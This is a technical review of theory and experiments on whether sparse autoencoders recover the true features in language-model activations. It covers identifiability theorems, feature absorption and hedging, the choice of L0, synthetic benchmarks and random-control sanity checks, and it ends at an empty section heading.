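Features are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave the classical result for m features in d dimensions with at most k active at a time. Their main requirement, called the spark condition, is that two different lists of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same vector. If there are at least 2k features, this means that any 2k of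 the directions are linearly independent, so k can be at most half of d. They proved that, with enough varied data, any dictionary of m directions that reconstructs every vector exactly, using at most k directions for each, must consist of the true directions, except possibly for their order and scale.

The proof is short when k = 1. Every vector lies along one true direction, so a second dictionary that also uses one direction per vector must contain a direction along that line. Two true directions can't match the same direction in the second dictionary, because they would lie on the same line, which the spark condition forbids. The m directions in the second dictionary therefore match the m true ones one to one. For larger k, the proof compares the subspaces that sets of k directions span.

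The three directions at 120 degrees show why recovery can fail when k is too large. If only one feature is active at a time, the data lie on three rays, so the directions can be read off from the rays. If two can be active, the data fill the plane, and any three directions that surround the origin can reconstruct every point exactly with two non-negative coefficients, so there is no reason to prefer the true directions.

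Real data fall well short of these conditions. One version of the theorem assumes k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k features. With 1,000 features and k = 3, that is about 665 million vectors. With 16,000 features and k = 32, it is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Fewer examples might be enough, but no corpus contains every combination of concepts. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which autoencoders for language models don't achieve, and that any rival dictionary has the same m and k. Nobody knows these values for a real layer.

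Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, removed the last of these restrictions. They call the true features atoms and suppose that there are M of them, with at most K active on any input. Their uniqueness theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions with non-negative strengths.
- Directions never nearly cancel. Any combination of up to 2K of them has at least a fixed fraction of the length of its list of coefficients. The rival dictionary must have the same property for its own number of active directions.
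- Every set of K features occurs, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

Under these assumptions, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K directions per input. An exact dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K of them on some input. An exact dictionary with the same M and K is the true dictionary. To prove the 2K result, which is the hardest part, Peng and colleagues linked each true direction to the directions in the other dictionary that build it. They showed that if the other dictionary always uses fewer than 2K directions per input, each true direction can be paired with its own direction in that dictionary, which must therefore have at least M directions.

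Of the assumptions, the one about combinations is most clearly false for language. A network might have one feature for punctuation and another for commas, but no text contains a comma without containing punctuation. Taken literally, the assumption also requires infinitely many inputs.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) studied whether separately trained autoencoders must agree. Researchers can measure agreement without knowing the true features. If the autoencoders disagree, at least one is wrong, though they could also agree and all be wrong. Nelson and colleagues proved that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents, so even a known dictionary may not determine which latents should be active. In an extreme case, the dictionary contains the same direction twice and an encoder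 can use either copy. The theorem doesn't show that trained autoencoders have such dictionaries.

They also proved that two autoencoders have nearly the same directions and activations under four conditions. Both must reconstruct almost every input accurately. The directions they use on any two inputs, taken together, must behave almost as if they were at right angles. No two latents may always occur together, and the activations must vary enough. The difference between the autoencoders then goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. On the language model Pythia-160M, however, their autoencoders had squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 for vectors of length one, far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees agreement.

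### Which features a smaller dictionary recovers

A real layer may have far more features than any autoencoder has latents. Peng and colleagues proved that an autoencoder with too few latents still recovers the features that are common enough compared with everything it leaves out, rather than learning mixtures of them. They call this the recovery principle.

Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, meaning the probability that it is active on an input. For a dictionary of width m, let T(m) be the total frequency of all the features beyond the m most common ones. The dictionary recovers feature i if

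pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or on the total number of features. Recovery here means that some learned direction is nearly parallel to the feature's direction, and that some latent, with a suitable threshold, is active on nearly the same inputs as the feature.

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, so that pᵢ = c/i² for some constant c, and the dictionary has 10,000 latents. The total frequency of the remaining features is

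T(10,000) = c/10,001² + c/10,002² + … ≈ c/10,000

so the condition becomes c/i² ≥ C · c/10,000, or i ≤ 100/√C. If C were 1, the theorem would guarantee the 100 most common features, which is 1% of the dictionary. If C were 4, it would guarantee 50. A dictionary with a million latents would recover about 1,000 features with C = 1, so the guaranteed number grows with width but its share of the dictionary shrinks.

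The guarantee is even weaker when rare features make up more of the total. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow a power law with an exponent near 1. If the frequencies of a million features did the same, the 990,000 features left out by a dictionary of 10,000 latents would have a total frequency of about 4.6c, where c is the frequency of the most common feature. The theorem would then guarantee nothing unless C is below about 0.2. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weak, and in simulations they recovered many more features than it guarantees.

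The proof begins with a dictionary of the m most common features. Its reconstructions are wrong only when a rarer feature is active, so its loss is at most proportional to T(m). The theorem assumes that the learned dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible at its width. When T(m) is small, the learned dictionary's loss must therefore be small too, so it must reconstruct combinations of common features accurately.

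Combinations of K common features fill a K-dimensional region, and the learned dictionary might use different directions in different parts of it. But because directions never nearly cancel, the best choice of directions can't change much between nearby vectors. Peng and colleagues used this to find a part of the region where a single set of K learned directions suffices. That part is large enough that those directions must span nearly the same subspace as the K features.

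The last step isolates one feature by comparing two sets that share only that feature. The subspaces of the two sets intersect in a single line, which is the feature's direction. The matching learned subspaces must intersect in nearly the same line, which gives a single learned direction.

This step works only if features sometimes occur apart, so the theorem assumes that whenever one feature is active, any other has at least some fixed chance of being absent. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary that has one word for a tree beside a sidewalk. The word is efficient as long as trees and sidewalks always appear together. Describing a tree on its own would require a second word that removes the sidewalk. Replacing these two words with "tree" and "sidewalk" would keep the vocabulary the same size, and a lone tree would then need only one word.

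The theorem also assumes that exactly K features are active on every input and that the dictionary uses this same K. Real tokens probably differ in how many features they contain. The theorem allows any rule for computing the coefficients, but a standard autoencoder has a one-step encoder, which O'Neill and colleagues proved can't always match the best sparse solution. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of the theorem's final statements. AI systems then proved the final statements, and the proof checker Lean verified those proofs. Experiments are needed to show whether the assumptions fit language models. So far they cover only embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

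### Where the loss is lowest

Training can find the true features only if those features give a low loss. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a simple autoencoder with the same weights in its encoder and decoder, no biases and no sparsity penalty. They assumed that the features' strengths are independent, follow the same distribution and are each zero with probability S, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product.

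As S approaches 1, nearly every nonzero vector contains a single feature. Cui and colleagues proved that, in this limit, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder's directions match the true ones, and that this solution is unique if there are exactly as many latents as features. The activations then also equal the true strengths. A lone feature activates its own latent correctly. Because no two different features' directions have a positive dot product, every other latent has a pre-activation of zero or less, which ReLU sets to zero.

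With several features active, the correct directions no longer give the correct strengths. Cui and colleagues use the three directions at 120 degrees, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The dot product of any two directions is −½, so the pre-activations are

- feature A: 0.7 − ½(0.5) − ½(0.3) = 0.3
- feature B: 0.5 − ½(0.7) − ½(0.3) = 0
- feature C: 0.3 − ½(0.7) − ½(0.5) = −0.3

After ReLU, the recovered strengths are (0.3, 0, 0), compared with true strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). Interference between the features causes all of this loss. An L1 penalty also shrinks activations, but this example doesn't use one.

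No method could have recovered the true strengths from this vector, because the three directions add up to zero and so (0.4, 0.2, 0) describes it just as exactly. The autoencoder's one-step encoder also misses this sparser description. It leaves out B and underestimates A, which makes the reconstruction wrong.

Interference can also change which feature looks strongest. In another example from Cui and colleagues, one feature has its own axis and a strength of 0.5. Two others point in opposite directions along a second axis, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The autoencoder returns 0.5 for the first feature, 0.2 for the second and 0 for the third, so the weakest feature looks the most active in the latents.

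Cui and colleagues also state that the true directions minimise the loss at any level of sparsity if they form opposite pairs or polygons. For the triangle, the claim needs at least one more condition. When A and B are both active with strength 1, the autoencoder returns half of the vector, so the squared error is 0.25. Multiplying all the weights by 1.1 lowers that error to about 0.16 and raises the error for a single active feature from 0 to about 0.04. If the two cases are equally common, this change lowers the average error from 0.125 to 0.10, although it makes the activations wrong even when only one feature is active.

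The recovery theorem needs extreme sparsity, which is hard to reach in a layer with many features. If a layer has 10,000 features and each is absent 99% of the time, 100 are active on an average token. To bring the average down to one, each would have to be absent 99.99% of the time. Autoencoders for language models commonly use dozens of latents per token, which suggests that real activations are far from this limit. The theorem's condition on dot products is also very restrictive. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions if no two have a positive dot product, but superposition is interesting because a layer might store many more features than that.

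A perfect reconstruction also doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the features. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders, again in the limit where features almost always occur alone. In that limit, the loss is zero whenever the autoencoder correctly reconstructs each feature on its own. When there are more latents than features, many solutions do this, and in some of them no latent matches any feature.

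An autoencoder can reconstruct its input exactly without recovering the features. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the autoencoder has four latents with the directions (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and their opposites. The first feature activates two latents, each at about 0.71. The decoder adds (½, ½) and (½, −½), which gives (1, 0) exactly. The second feature works the same way. The reconstruction error is therefore zero, even though every latent's direction is at least 45 degrees from both features.

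Limiting the autoencoder to one active latent would rule this solution out, because it needs two. An L1 penalty would also make it less favorable, because the two activations add up to 1.41 instead of 1. This agrees with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, in which exact reconstruction identifies the features only if the dictionary uses no more than the right number of directions. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence of recovery when nobody knows that number.

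### Whether training reaches the true features

Gradient descent can stop at a poor solution because no small change improves it. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The first latent has an activation of 1 for either feature and a decoder direction of (½, ½), while the second is dead. The autoencoder reconstructs both features as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ for each. No other decoder would reduce the error with this encoder, and changing the first latent's encoder weights wouldn't reduce it with this decoder. The autoencoder therefore keeps using one latent for two unrelated features, even though using the second latent would remove the error.

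They proved that such traps are common in their setting. Each way an encoder can divide the features among the latents has a corresponding trap if it gives at least one latent two or more features. This helps to explain why restarting dead latents works. The result doesn't show how often training ends in a trap, which depends on the starting point and the optimiser. Like their other results, it assumes that features almost always occur alone.

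Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that one training method does reach the true features under certain conditions. Their method, bias adaptation, has no sparsity penalty and doesn't limit the number of latents per token. It gives each latent a target for how often it should be active:

1. Update the weights by gradient descent on the reconstruction error, leaving the encoder's biases alone.
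2. Every 50 steps or so, measure how often each latent has recently been active.
3. If a latent has been active more often than its target, lower its bias by a fraction of its largest recent pre-activation.
4. If it has almost never been active, raise its bias.

Some features are much more common than others, so for language models Chen and colleagues divided the latents into groups with different target activation frequencies. The first group's target was 10% of tokens, and each later group's target was half that of the group before it.

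The proof concerns a simplified version in which all latents share one fixed bias. Suppose a latent starts out slightly better aligned with one feature than with any other. Because its bias is negative, it is active mostly on vectors that contain this feature. Each update moves its weights towards a weighted average of the vectors that activate it, and the feature is what those vectors have in common. As the latent becomes better aligned with the feature, its activity becomes more limited to vectors that contain the feature, which improves the next update. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, after a fixed number of updates every feature has a latent that points in almost exactly its direction.

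The theorem assumes an enormous number of random latents so that every feature gets a favourable start. If each vector contains three equally strong features out of n, and each latent is active 1% of the time, the required width is about n × 100³, or a million latents per feature. The related simulations by Chen and colleagues used at most three latents per feature. Real training is more efficient because a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the reconstruction error, which leaves the other latents to learn something else. The proof removes this interaction, which is much of what makes ordinary training work, by making the autoencoder's output vanishingly small.

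The theorem also assumes random feature directions and features of roughly equal frequency. Under the power law with exponent 2, the hundredth feature is 10,000 times rarer than the first, well outside the range the theorem is designed for. In one simulation, the basic method recovered far fewer of the weaker features once they were less than about 0.3 times as common as the others. Using groups with different targets improved recovery.

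The assumption that matters most for language limits how often features occur together. Among the inputs where one feature is active, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. For 65,536 features, the limit is 1/256, or about 0.4%. Chen and colleagues need the same condition to prove that the features are identifiable, and recovery in their simulations dropped sharply near this threshold. "Punctuation" is active on every token where "comma" is, and many less obvious pairs, such as "France" and "Paris", would also exceed 0.4%.

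### Why features that occur together are hard to pin down

When one feature is never active without another, even perfect data can't determine both directions. Suppose a child feature, such as "comma", is active only when its parent, "punctuation", is too. Write their strengths as z_c and z_p and their directions as a_c and a_p. For any number λ of zero or more,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

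The right-hand side subtracts λ times the parent's direction from the child's direction and makes up for it by increasing the parent's strength whenever the child is active. Peng and colleagues point out that both descriptions are equally sparse because the same features are active on the same inputs.

For example, let "punctuation" have the direction (1, 0) and "comma" the direction (0, 1), both with strength 1. A comma then produces the vector (1, 1). With λ = 1, "punctuation" has strength 2 on commas and "comma" has the direction (−1, 1). The sum is still 2(1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). Other punctuation marks give (1, 0) in both descriptions. The direction for "comma" has turned by 45 degrees, and we can't tell from the data which description the network uses. This is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a network by adding a latent's direction to its activations.

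A negative λ is more harmful, but it is possible only while the parent's strength stays at zero or above. With λ = −1 in the same example, the comma's direction becomes (1, 1) and the parent's strength on commas falls to zero. The description is still exact and uses one fewer active latent, so training for sparsity favours it. Researchers call this merging feature absorption because the specific latent takes over part of the general latent's role. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to discourage it.

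Tang and colleagues proved a related result about hierarchies. For example, if an encoder can produce a latent that responds to every breed of dog, it can also produce one that responds to every breed except border collies, along with a separate latent for border collies. Absorption is therefore one of the patterns in which training might get stuck, but the result doesn't show that training will end up there.

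Peng and colleagues extended the recovery principle to a simple hierarchy, in which each parent has two children and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. They proved that if the family is common enough, a large enough dictionary has latents that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. The theorem does not cover the directions of these latents, as expected from the identity. It again requires allowing the right number of active latents, because a tighter limit favors merging the parent into its children.

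The guarantee also requires enough latents for the whole family. With only one, the best choice is a mixture dominated by the parent. With two, it is one latent for each parent–child combination, so no latent responds to the whole family. With three, the parent can have its own latent. The theory therefore predicts that a general latent can disappear as a dictionary grows and return when it grows further, which experiments with retrained autoencoders can test.

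### The cost of keeping concepts separate

An autoencoder can benefit from mixing features even when they don't form a hierarchy. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat an autoencoder as a way of compressing activation vectors. Its rate is L0, the average number of active latents, and its distortion is the average squared error. They define polysemanticity as 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between a latent's direction and the closest true concept, averaged over the latents. A latent that points exactly at one concept scores 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores ½.

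Requiring less polysemanticity provably never lowers the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best achievable distortion at a given rate. This is true of any data, almost by definition, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. The harder question is when keeping concepts separate actually raises the rate or distortion.

To answer it, Mencattini and colleagues made the problem much simpler. The concepts are at right angles and are either present with strength 1 or absent, and each latent represents either one concept or a sum of several. If every latent represents one concept, then

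rate + distortion = average number of concepts present

because representing a concept adds one active latent, and leaving it out adds a squared error of 1. The only way to reduce the total is to let one latent stand for several concepts.

Suppose an autoencoder has only two latents for three concepts. Concepts i and j occur together on 6% of tokens and each occurs alone on another 2%, while the third concept occurs on 20% of tokens and never overlaps with them. If the autoencoder gives latents to j and the third concept, it misses i on 8% of tokens, for an average error of 0.08. If it instead uses one mixed latent for i and j, it is wrong only on the 4% of tokens where one of them occurs alone, for an average error of 0.04. If i and j occurred together on 2% of tokens and alone on 6% each, the mixed latent would be worse, with an error of 0.12 compared with 0.08.

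In this comparison, mixing lowers the error exactly when i is present in more than half of the cases where j is. Mencattini and colleagues stress that this depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation. This is true in general, since two independent concepts that are each present 60% of the time would satisfy the condition. But sparse features are present on far fewer than half of tokens, so they can satisfy it only if they are positively correlated.

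The toy model leaves out much of what makes real activations difficult. Its concepts are at right angles, so they can't outnumber the dimensions and there is no superposition. It also leaves out the way concepts in a real network vary in strength. The three-concept example also depends on having too few latents, although a tight limit on L0 creates similar pressure in a wider autoencoder, because one mixed latent counts less toward the limit than two separate ones.

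Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the distortion requires different training data. The condition matters because researchers may accept worse reconstruction in return for cleaner latents, as they do with Matryoshka autoencoders.

They also used the theorem to test existing measures of interpretability. They reasoned that if one autoencoder has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, it should be more polysemantic, because it has met stricter limits. Among TopK autoencoders for Google's Gemma, a score based on explanations written by a language model gave the opposite ranking in 89% of such pairs. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because the theorem concerns the least polysemantic autoencoder that could exist within each set of limits, and ordinary training isn't designed to find that one. A trained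 autoencoder may be far more polysemantic than its limits require, so even a perfectly accurate measure could fail this test.

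## Tests with known features and with random controls

Theorems about feature recovery depend on conditions that real activations may not meet, and they cover only some kinds of training. Experiments can test some of the cases the theorems leave out. In some experiments, researchers invent the features, train an ordinary autoencoder on vectors built from them and check whether its latents match those features. In others, they replace part of the autoencoder or the network with random numbers and check whether the usual scores fall, as they should if the scores reflect what was learned in training.

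### Recovering features that researchers invented

In their 2022 interim report, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge drew random directions, summed a few at a time and trained autoencoders on the resulting vectors. Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Their autoencoders recovered the directions almost perfectly when they had enough latents and the L1 penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

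Early tests of this kind typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made the problem much harder by putting 3,200 features, each a random direction, in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active in each vector, with strengths around 1. Every autoencoder had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the true number of features and the average number active.

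When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The team then gave the features frequencies ranging from about 1 in 300,000 vectors to 1 in 16. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reflect this difference. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which is consistent with the theorems on which features a dictionary finds first.

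TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, so the data contained enough information to identify the directions, and the other types failed for another reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every vector leaves less room for alternative descriptions. Real tokens probably vary in how many features they contain, so a strict limit may help less with them.

The test is also harsh in how much the features interfere with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size. With 20 features active at strength 1, the interference along an absent feature's direction is typically √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features then appear with a strength above 1, the true strength of the active ones. An encoder that measured projections onto the true directions and kept the 20 largest would mostly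 keep the wrong features. TopK's 99.9% concerns only the directions, so its latents may still have been active on many vectors that didn't contain their features.

Real features are correlated, which would make a realistic test harder than the one Korznikov and colleagues ran, as they argue. But real layers may also have less interference, which would make the test easier. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 2,304 dimensions, so even 200 active features would give interference of only about 0.3.

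### A larger and more realistic set of features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The features are correlated and differ in frequency, and a vector contains 34 of them on average. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because dictionaries for language models are probably also too small for all the features in a layer.

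No type of autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. The test treats each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best and computes its F1 score. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels, which the autoencoders didn't have, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. This shows that a linear readout can detect these features almost perfectly, so the autoencoders' mistakes can't come from the features being nonlinear or hidden.

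The test also gives some support to Anthropic's preference for a simple encoder. A matching pursuit autoencoder chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the vectors better than the other types did but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose but it matched the features less well. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions. Stronger encoders don't always have this problem, but you can't tell from a lower reconstruction error whether they do.

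Korznikov and colleagues tested their four types of autoencoder on the same data and again found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best among the types they trained, which did not include TopK. The two groups also measured recovery differently: one took the closest latent for each feature, while the other paired each latent with a different feature. It is therefore unclear which type recovers features best, even when the true features are known.

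If a method fails to recover the known features in synthetic data, that is strong evidence against it, because the data are built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. Recovering them is weaker evidence in the method's favor, since a real layer may contain structure that nobody thought to include in the synthetic data.

### Feature hedging when there are too few latents

An autoencoder with too few latents can't represent every feature separately. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that whenever the features are correlated, such an autoencoder mixes parts of the missing features into the latents it has, which they call feature hedging. Ideally, it would represent some features cleanly and ignore the rest.

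The cause is the squared error. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent, which has an activation of 1 when feature A is present and 0 otherwise. A second feature, B, is at right angles to A and also has strength 1 when present. The autoencoder can't detect B, so the best it can do is include B's average strength in the reconstruction. When A is absent, only the offset b_dec can supply this average. When A is present, the latent's direction can add to it or subtract from it. The best amount of B in the latent's direction is therefore

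(frequency of B when A is present) − (frequency of B when A is absent)

The table applies this to the four cases that Chanin and colleagues tested.

| Relation between A and B | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | B in the offset | B in A's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
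| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Trained autoencoders followed this pattern. When A and B were independent, the latent pointed along A alone and the offset contained 0.2 of B. When B occurred only with A, the latent contained about a quarter as much of B as of A. When A and B were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of B.

A strong L1 penalty prevented the mixing when the features were only positively correlated, because a mixed latent also responds when B occurs alone, which increases the penalty. It didn't help in the other two cases, where mixing doesn't make the latent active more often.

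Hedging is easy to confuse with feature absorption, the merging of a general feature into a specific latent. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse as the dictionary grows. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, so changing the width reduces one problem but worsens the other. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but worsens hedging, because its inner groups of latents act as very narrow autoencoders.

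To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the fact that a new latent should draw its feature out of the old latents that had partly absorbed it. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy with 64 extra latents, and train both versions on another 250 million tokens.
3. Compare the directions of the original latents in the two versions.
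4. Measure how much of the difference lies along the 64 new directions, and subtract the amount that lies along 64 random ones.

A result above zero indicates hedging. In tests on Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 and below, but it never reached zero. Latents in real dictionaries therefore probably contain small amounts of other features, even if the examples that activate them most strongly look clean. The test can't measure how much mixing remains, because adding 64 latents removes only the mixing that involves the features those latents learn.

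### When too few latents may be active

An autoencoder with the right number of latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Suppose features A and B are both present but only A's latent can be active. The reconstruction then lacks B. If A and B often occur together, adding some of B's direction to A's reduces the average error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed how sensitive training can be to the choice of L0. They used five features at right angles to each other, with two active on average and one positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. When they started another autoencoder at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the correlated feature, or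 a negative component when the correlations were negative. A theorem in the paper shows that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, which explains why the autoencoder didn't stay at the correct solution.

A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the true feature directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders such as TopK and JumpReLU by plotting error against L0. When L0 is below the true value, a perfect dictionary would rank below a corrupted one on such a plot.

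Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but less severely. With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training gave the correct features, but starting too low and raising it did not, because the autoencoder kept the mixed features it had already learned. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry on the SynthSAEBench data, where all four types of autoencoder matched the true directions better with k = 100 than with k = 20, although 20 is closer to the true average of 34.

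Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions will overlap, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents should be lowest near the correct L0. This method worked on the toy data. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 classification tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents were also most accurate at an L0 near 200.

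Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so if these results generalise, a lot of published latents are mixtures. But in one Gemma layer, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

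### Autoencoders with random parts

On a real network, researchers can't compare latents with the true features, but they can check whether an autoencoder that has learned less gets lower scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
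- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that the latents detect are random, but training sets their thresholds and directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The abstract compares the restricted autoencoders with the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), classification with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The figures for the restricted autoencoders come from more than one version. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at Gemma's layer 12.

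| Version | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to ordinary training on classification but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder came close to ordinary training on editing but fell further behind on classification. Across the models and layers, ordinary training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing, but the differences were much smaller than one would hope to see between learned and random directions.

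In the editing test, researchers replace some of the latents' activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would never change the chosen fact and would always preserve the others, so it should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor by that standard. In Llama, even the ordinary autoencoders scored only about 0.53, so the test could hardly have distinguished them from random controls.

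The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting point, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but it can be useful without doing so, and its encoder is also free to learn.

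Requiring a cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a fairer test, because it reduces the largest possible component at right angles to about 0.3. Under this restriction, explained variance dropped to 0.69, but the classification score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. These two scores are therefore not very sensitive to how much training has shaped the directions.

A simpler weakness of the interpretability score is that it hardly tests the decoder directions. Like other automated scores, it is based on what activates a latent. That depends on the encoder, which is trained without restriction in both decoder baselines. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5, so some random patterns look interpretable, but many fewer than learned ones.

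Classification scores tend to improve when there are many latents to choose from, as with the GPT-4 autoencoders. Even a random dictionary of this size is likely to contain a few latents that roughly track a given concept.

If a new autoencoder clearly beats all three controls on a test, its score probably reflects something it has learned. If it doesn't, its latents may still be good, but the score isn't evidence that they are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself.

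### Autoencoders for untrained networks

Another control randomises the network rather than the autoencoder. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of learned features should give it a low score. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a stricter control, they also fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word had no consistent representation.

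In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the stricter control scored close to chance.

The stricter control suggests why a random network can score so well. Such a network still gives similar vectors to different occurrences of the same word. It can also preserve sparse structure in its input. If a vector is x₁a₁ + x₂a₂, multiplying it by any matrix W gives x₁(Wa₁) + x₂(Wa₂), so the same features are active with the same strengths and only their directions change. A latent that responds to one word is easy to explain correctly, but the explanation doesn't show anything that the network learned.

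The latents did differ in a way that the score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it stayed low because most latents responded to one or a few tokens.

However, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random models in their smallest models, so the two results are compatible. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text differs from chess because its concepts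 are already sparse in the input. For example, a word like "serendipitous" is rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

Their result means that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones. They say explicitly that it doesn't mean autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to several languages and to pictures, is much harder to explain by word identity. This control weakens evidence of that kind less than it weakens an average over random latents.

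### Testing the scores against known features

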